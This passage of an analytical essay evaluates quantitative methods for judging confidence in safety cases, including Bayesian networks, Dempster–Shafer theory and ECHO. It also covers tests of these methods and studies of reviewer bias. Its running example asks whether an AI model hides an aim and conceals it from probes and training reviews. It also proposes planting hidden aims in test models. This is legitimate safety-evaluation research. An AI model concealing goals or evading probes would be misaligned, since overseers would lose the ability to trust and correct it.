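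Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by mixing strong and weak models. Adding five open models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of the three strongest models. They also found that errors concentrated in a small group of judges can make the majority less reliable while lowering the average correlation. A safety team would therefore need more than a single correlation figure to decide how to combine its reviewers' opinions.

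A deliberate search for defeaters looks for the shared factor itself. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a different team to write a "countercase", a safety case for the opposite conclusion. The second team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. A team trying to show that the model has a hidden aim would have to explain the favourable results of all ten studies, which would give it a strong reason to attack the method they share. However, Bloomfield and Rushby note that if the second team works entirely independently, its argument may be organised so differently that its objections are irrelevant to the original case.

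Lists of known defeaters can make the search more systematic. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) includes mistakes such as concluding that a drone's battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. An assessor could use that entry to question a clean record of honesty tests. But people compile such lists from failures they already understand, and a new kind of model may fail in an unlisted way.

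Even after a thorough search, the reviewer may suspect that some shared factor remains. She could use a worst-case rule such as the Fréchet bound, which would give ten supporting arguments no more credit than the best of them. In a network, she can instead add a node for "something unknown makes every study favourable". If she has ten studies with ten separate methods and gives this node a probability of 0.1, the combined likelihood ratio falls from 357 to just under 10, and the posterior from 0.997 to 0.91. Almost all the remaining doubt comes from a figure she has no evidence for, but her colleagues can see it and ask what would justify a lower one. In ECHO, "something unknown" and a hidden aim would jointly explain all ten results, so this vague suspicion would score the same as a specific flaw in the method.

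## How the methods have performed when tested

Most of the figures so far came from running the methods on an invented case, which shows how a method behaves but not whether its results can be trusted. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed 12 proposals for calculating confidence in a safety argument, looking for evidence that the results can be trusted. Five proposals used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related schemes such as Jøsang's, and one used weighted averages.

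Most people who proposed a method had only shown an example in which it gave a plausible answer. Two groups had done more. One of them, Nair and colleagues, presented their method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would make assessments of evidence more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral, but none of them had data on accuracy, and people in surveys often give the answer they think the researchers want.

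Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge short arguments on a verbal scale. When a student judged the same argument twice, the two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 steps on the scale, depending on the kind of argument. The method's answers differed from the students' by 0.7 to 1.1 steps, so it predicted a student's answer about as well as the student could repeat it. However, Cyra and Górski had tuned the method on the same answers, and agreement with students doesn't show that the method's answers are correct.

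### A search for counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway first reproduced each proposal's own example to check that they understood the method. They then changed a few inputs and looked for an implausible result. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, which made it hard to object that they had misapplied the method. They found counterexamples for nine of the 12 proposals. They did not test the other three this way. Two had no worked example that they could reproduce. They reproduced the example for the third, an early network method by Hobbs and Lloyd, but found that example unsuitable for building plausible variants.

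One counterexample concerns a network by Zhao and colleagues for the claim that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. The probability that they eliminated both is 0.9. The claim also requires "adequate premises", which depend on whether the list of hazards is complete. If it is complete, the premises are certainly adequate. If it is incomplete but the missing information is obtainable, they are adequate with probability 0.8. If the missing information is unobtainable, the table again makes them certainly adequate. The remaining nodes have no effect in this example, so:

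P(system is safe) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × o × (1 − c))

Here c is the probability that the list is complete, and o is the probability that any missing information is obtainable. Zhao and colleagues set c at 85%. Graydon and Holloway tried 99.9% and 0.1%:

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Published confidence in safety | Recalculated with o = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.98% |
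| 85% | 89.460% | 87.7% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% | 74.7% |

The last column is needed because the printed inputs give an o of 0.85, but the published results follow only if o is 0.2. The counterexample works with either value, because an assessor who is almost sure that the engineers have missed a hazard should not be 86%, or even 75%, confident that the system is safe.

Under the formula, confidence can't fall below 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, however incomplete the list is. If nobody can obtain the missing information, confidence stays at 0.9, as if nothing were missing. If an incomplete list always made the premises inadequate, the formula would reduce to 0.9 × c, which gives 76.5% for the original input and 0.09% for the pessimistic one. The fault is therefore in two entries of a table that Zhao and colleagues had themselves called "very arbitrary", and Graydon and Holloway do not claim that probability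 theory is wrong. The original example gave a believable 89%, so readers had no reason to check those entries.

Other counterexamples have different causes. Graydon and Holloway extended a Dempster–Shafer example by Ayoub and colleagues to 21 hazards, with formal proofs that engineers had eliminated 20 of them. Belief that the argument was sufficient was 0.801. If someone had entered one proof's premises wrongly, making the proof worthless, belief fell only to 0.765. Describing the first 19 hazards as one broad hazard then lowered it to 0.079, although the system and the evidence had not changed.

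The European project SERENE proposed a network that estimates the frequency and severity of failures separately. Graydon and Holloway described two systems with four kinds of failure each. The most frequent failure is the mildest in the first system and the most severe in the second. By their figures, the expected harm from the second system is about a million times greater, but the network gives both the same safety rating.

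### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their December 2025 rules are immune to these counterexamples. Their main defence is that Assurance 2.0 checks an argument's logic before anyone calculates a probability. Suppose that an argument has 20 equally weighted subclaims, 19 with a confidence of 95% and one with 5%. The average is 90.5%, which hides the weak subclaim. Under Assurance 2.0 the assessors would never have accepted that subclaim as true, so they would stop and repair the argument. The same applies to Zhao's hazard list at 0.1%. If the assessors calculated anyway, multiplying by confidence in the list would give the sensible 0.09%. (Bloomfield and Rushby print 0.009%, because they misquote the input as 0.01%.)

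This defence works when the weak subclaim is obviously too weak to accept. It is less effective when the subclaim has a probability of 70%, which some assessors might accept as true. If the other 19 subclaims are at 95%, the average is 93.75%, barely lower than if all 20 were at 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the probabilities to draw attention to such a subclaim. They will if the reader checks each one, but a manager who reads only the top-level figure will miss it.

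Bloomfield and Rushby also reply to the complaint about regrouping hazards. Averaging subclaims at 95% and 50% gives 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten parts at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived, because a partition should follow natural divisions and each part of a divided test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole. Their own weighted rule provides a better answer. If the weights represent shares of the risk, each of the ten parts gets a tenth of the original weight and the result stays at 72.5%, though the assessor must then estimate those shares.

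The reply therefore deals with most of the counterexamples, but Graydon and Holloway's main complaint was that proposers had not shown their methods to be trustworthy. They wanted experiments or historical studies, but Bloomfield and Rushby answer with arguments about examples. The logical check also depends on assessors' judgement, and its reliability would also have to be tested. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case could not test the new arithmetic because the reviewers never reached that step.

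Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different people get similar results when they apply a method to the same argument, and whether results are also similar when people write different but acceptable arguments for the same system. ECHO does badly on the second test in the running example, where entering the rival as two propositions instead of one can turn acceptance into rejection. Graydon and Holloway also suggest checking whether systems with higher confidence scores have fewer accidents.

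### How much work the methods require

Graydon and Holloway doubted that some of the methods were practical for a full-sized safety case. Nair's method, for instance, requires a supporting argument with at least 51 elements for every item of evidence. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated how much work three other methods would take. They based the typical argument size on six published cases, including those for the Large Hadron Collider's machine protection system and a medical ventilator. The cases had 261 to 503 elements, averaging 370.

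They then modelled an argument of about that size as a regular tree with 226 claims and 132 items of evidence. The network method was Hobbs and Lloyd's, which uses noisy-AND and noisy-OR instead of full probability tables. The Dempster–Shafer method asks for a decision and a confidence level for each item of evidence. Certus, Diemert and Weber's own method, uses verbal levels of belief and rules for combining them. The model's "average case" assumes that software supplies sensible defaults for four steps out of five:

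| Method | Judgements without defaults | Judgements in the average case | Estimated hours in the average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

Fourteen hours is little time to spend on a safety-critical system, but the figure is based on guesses. Diemert and Weber assumed that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes and each judgement about a step in the argument takes 30 seconds, and they call their estimates rough illustrations. About 11 of the network's 14 hours go on evidence, which any careful reviewer would have to read anyway. Thirty seconds seems far too short to judge the strength of a difficult link, given how hard the nuclear assessor found such questions. If each judgement about a step also took five minutes, the network would take about 40 hours.

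The number of judgements is more informative than the hours. In the modelled tree, each claim rests on fewer than two others on average, so even full probability tables would need only two to four entries for a typical step. Critics of networks fear rapid growth in table size, which comes from steps with many premises, and real cases contain some of these steps. The tree also leaves out connections between branches, such as a method that several studies share. Adding those connections would require more judgements, which would be among the hardest to make. Diemert and Weber did not examine ECHO or test whether any method's answers are accurate.

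They started from a survey they had published with C. Shortt in 2025, which found that the extra effort was a major barrier to practitioners' use of formal methods for assessing confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby report from the same study that practitioners also doubted whether a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number" and whether quantitative methods gave trustworthy results. They add that few participants in this or earlier studies showed much enthusiasm for such methods. These doubts match the gap in the evidence that Graydon and Holloway found, though they don't show that the methods are inaccurate.

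### Ratings of evidence that follow the verdict

The most relevant experiments on coherence concern the people who would supply a method's inputs. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked students to judge an invented libel case in which a software company had collapsed after an investor posted a negative message about it on an Internet bulletin board. The two sides disputed six points, such as whether the message was well founded, whether the investor had acted out of spite, and whether the Internet was more like a newspaper or a telephone system.

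Before learning about the case, the students rated similar claims about unrelated people and companies. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from −5 (against Quest) to 5 (for Quest). The effect size is partial eta squared, calculated here from the published test statistics. It is the share of otherwise unexplained variation that is associated with the shift towards the student's own verdict.

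| | Before, later for Quest | Before, later for Smith | After, for Quest | After, for Smith | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (48 students analysed) | 0.37 | −0.20 | 1.42 | −1.56 | 0.45 |
| Experiment 2 (19 students, a week between ratings) | −0.34 | −0.30 | 0.94 | −1.03 | 0.31 |

In the first experiment, the gap between the two groups grew from 0.57 to 2.98 points. The students split 26 to 22 on the verdict, yet three-quarters of them rated their confidence in their decision at one of the top two levels. Their opinions on different points also became more consistent with one another. At first, only two of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict were significantly positive, but afterwards 20 were.

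The shift appeared before students gave a verdict, so it did not come from defending one. Holyoak and Simon told some students to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and asked in the meantime for a preliminary leaning and a set of ratings. Those ratings showed the shift and did not change significantly after the final verdict. The main analysis left out six students in this group who changed sides, which could exaggerate the effect. But the 24 students who gave ratings only before the case and after the verdict showed the same shift, and Holyoak and Simon excluded none of them.

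Holyoak and Simon also found that giving people different information about one issue shifted their ratings of that issue and of others that had little or nothing to do with it (Simon, 2004). *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports later work in which the pattern stayed the same when the researchers varied the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof. A stricter threshold for releasing a model would therefore not necessarily make reviewers' ratings more independent of their conclusions. *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning* (Read, Snow and Simon, 2003) found similar processes in social reasoning, which resembles judging whether a model has a hidden aim.

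Some of this shifting could be rational. A reviewer who learns that a witness was wrong about one thing has reason to trust him less about another, and a Bayesian network with a node for his reliability would make the same adjustment. But whether the Internet resembles a newspaper has no bearing on whether Smith was spiteful. The students also all read the same case, and those who reached opposite verdicts shifted in opposite directions on these points.

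### Why this matters for judgements of fit

ECHO is partly a model of this kind of thinking, and Holyoak and Simon used an extended version of it to model their results. If a reviewer's leaning has already affected her judgments about what explains what, ECHO will treat that leaning as evidence, much as it passed on the disagreement between Byrne's two jurors.

In the running example, a single judgement can make the difference. Suppose that three reviewers see the same clean results and use the same ECHO settings as before:

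| The reviewer's judgement | H | R |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious of the model: R also explains the clean training review | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| As in the original example | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Inclined to trust the model: R does not really explain the clean probe reading | 0.62 | −0.24 |

Each judgement is defensible. A hidden aim might arise from a reward too subtle for the review to find, and a concealing model might be unable to control what a probe detects. The suspicious reviewer's judgements lead to a tie, while the trusting reviewer's lead to a clear rejection of R.

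The obvious remedy is to fix the explanatory links before anyone runs the probe, by having reviewers write down which hypotheses would explain a clean reading and which would explain an alarm. The experiments give this idea some support, because before the students read the case, their ratings were mostly near neutral and only weakly related to one another. A written record would also be better than asking reviewers later what they originally thought. When Holyoak and Simon asked students to recall their first ratings two weeks later, those who had decided for Smith remembered an average of −1.32, when the actual average was −0.30. With 18 participants, the difference between the two groups' recollections fell just short of statistical significance.

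Fixing the links prevents reviewers from revising them to suit the result, but it can't remove a leaning they already have. In the first experiment, students who would later decide for Quest were already much more favourable to regulating the Internet than the other students were (1.96 versus −1.09). A developer's safety team usually knows which conclusion its employer hopes for before it lists any explanations. The team must also add links for surprising evidence after seeing that evidence, which is often the most important. Having a different person judge each pair of hypothesis and evidence, without seeing the other pairs, might limit how much a leaning spreads from one judgement to the next, but this would need to be tested on safety reviewers.

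### Biases in eliciting probabilities

A Bayesian network has the same problem. Holyoak and Simon's students rated how far they agreed with claims, which is close to what an expert does when she gives a probability. In the network for the running example, a suspicious reviewer might decide that the training review is worthless, which would lower the posterior for H from 0.958 to 0.919. A trusting reviewer might lower her estimate of the chance that a model with a hidden aim gets past the probe from 0.5 to 0.3, which would raise the posterior to 0.974. With the earlier release threshold of 0.95, these two reviewers would reach opposite decisions.

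Estimating probabilities also introduces its own biases. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow and estimates that stay close to the first number they see. They neglect base rates, as in the earlier example of the software test, and they can rate a compound claim as more probable than one of its parts. Graydon and Holloway warn that readers may also trust a precise number more than a verbal judgement based on equally little evidence.

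Analysts can address several of these biases. They can check whether an expert's 90% ranges contain the right answer nine times out of ten on questions with known answers, and they can find base-rate errors by repeating the calculation. A shift towards the emerging verdict is harder to correct because it affects many inputs at once. If a reviewer overstates the likelihood ratio of one item by 20%, the posterior for H rises from 0.958 to 0.965. If her leaning towards the verdict inflates all three ratios by 20%, it rises to 0.975. These errors would accumulate as the number of items grew, whereas independent errors would partly cancel.

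Such errors are still easier to detect in a Bayesian network than in a coherence-based assessment. If a network uses a miss rate of 0.3 for a probe, researchers can test that figure on model organisms, but they have less to measure in a coherence judgement such as "R does not really explain the clean reading".

### The missing record of outcomes

None of this research compares confidence in safety claims with how often the claims turned out to be true. Graydon and Holloway explain that this is difficult in conventional engineering because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. With a large enough archive of these arguments, researchers could at least check whether systems with higher confidence scores had fewer accidents.

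Even a modest check would need many cases. By the earlier arithmetic for failure-free trials, researchers would have to examine 59 independent claims rated at 95%, and find them all true, to be 95% confident that such claims are true at least 95% of the time. For claims rated at 99.9%, they would need about 3,000 to be equally confident that at least 99.9% are true.

For claims like H, a larger archive would not be enough, because researchers could not tell which claims had been true. ECHO's matches with historical scientific disputes don't solve this problem, since later science settled those disputes. Researchers could plant hidden aims in some models, then have reviewers assess all the models by each method without knowing which had them. That would show whether either method can separate those models from honest ones, and how far reviewers agree. It would not show how often a claim that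 a real developer makes with 95% confidence is correct, because the researchers would have chosen how many models had hidden aims.
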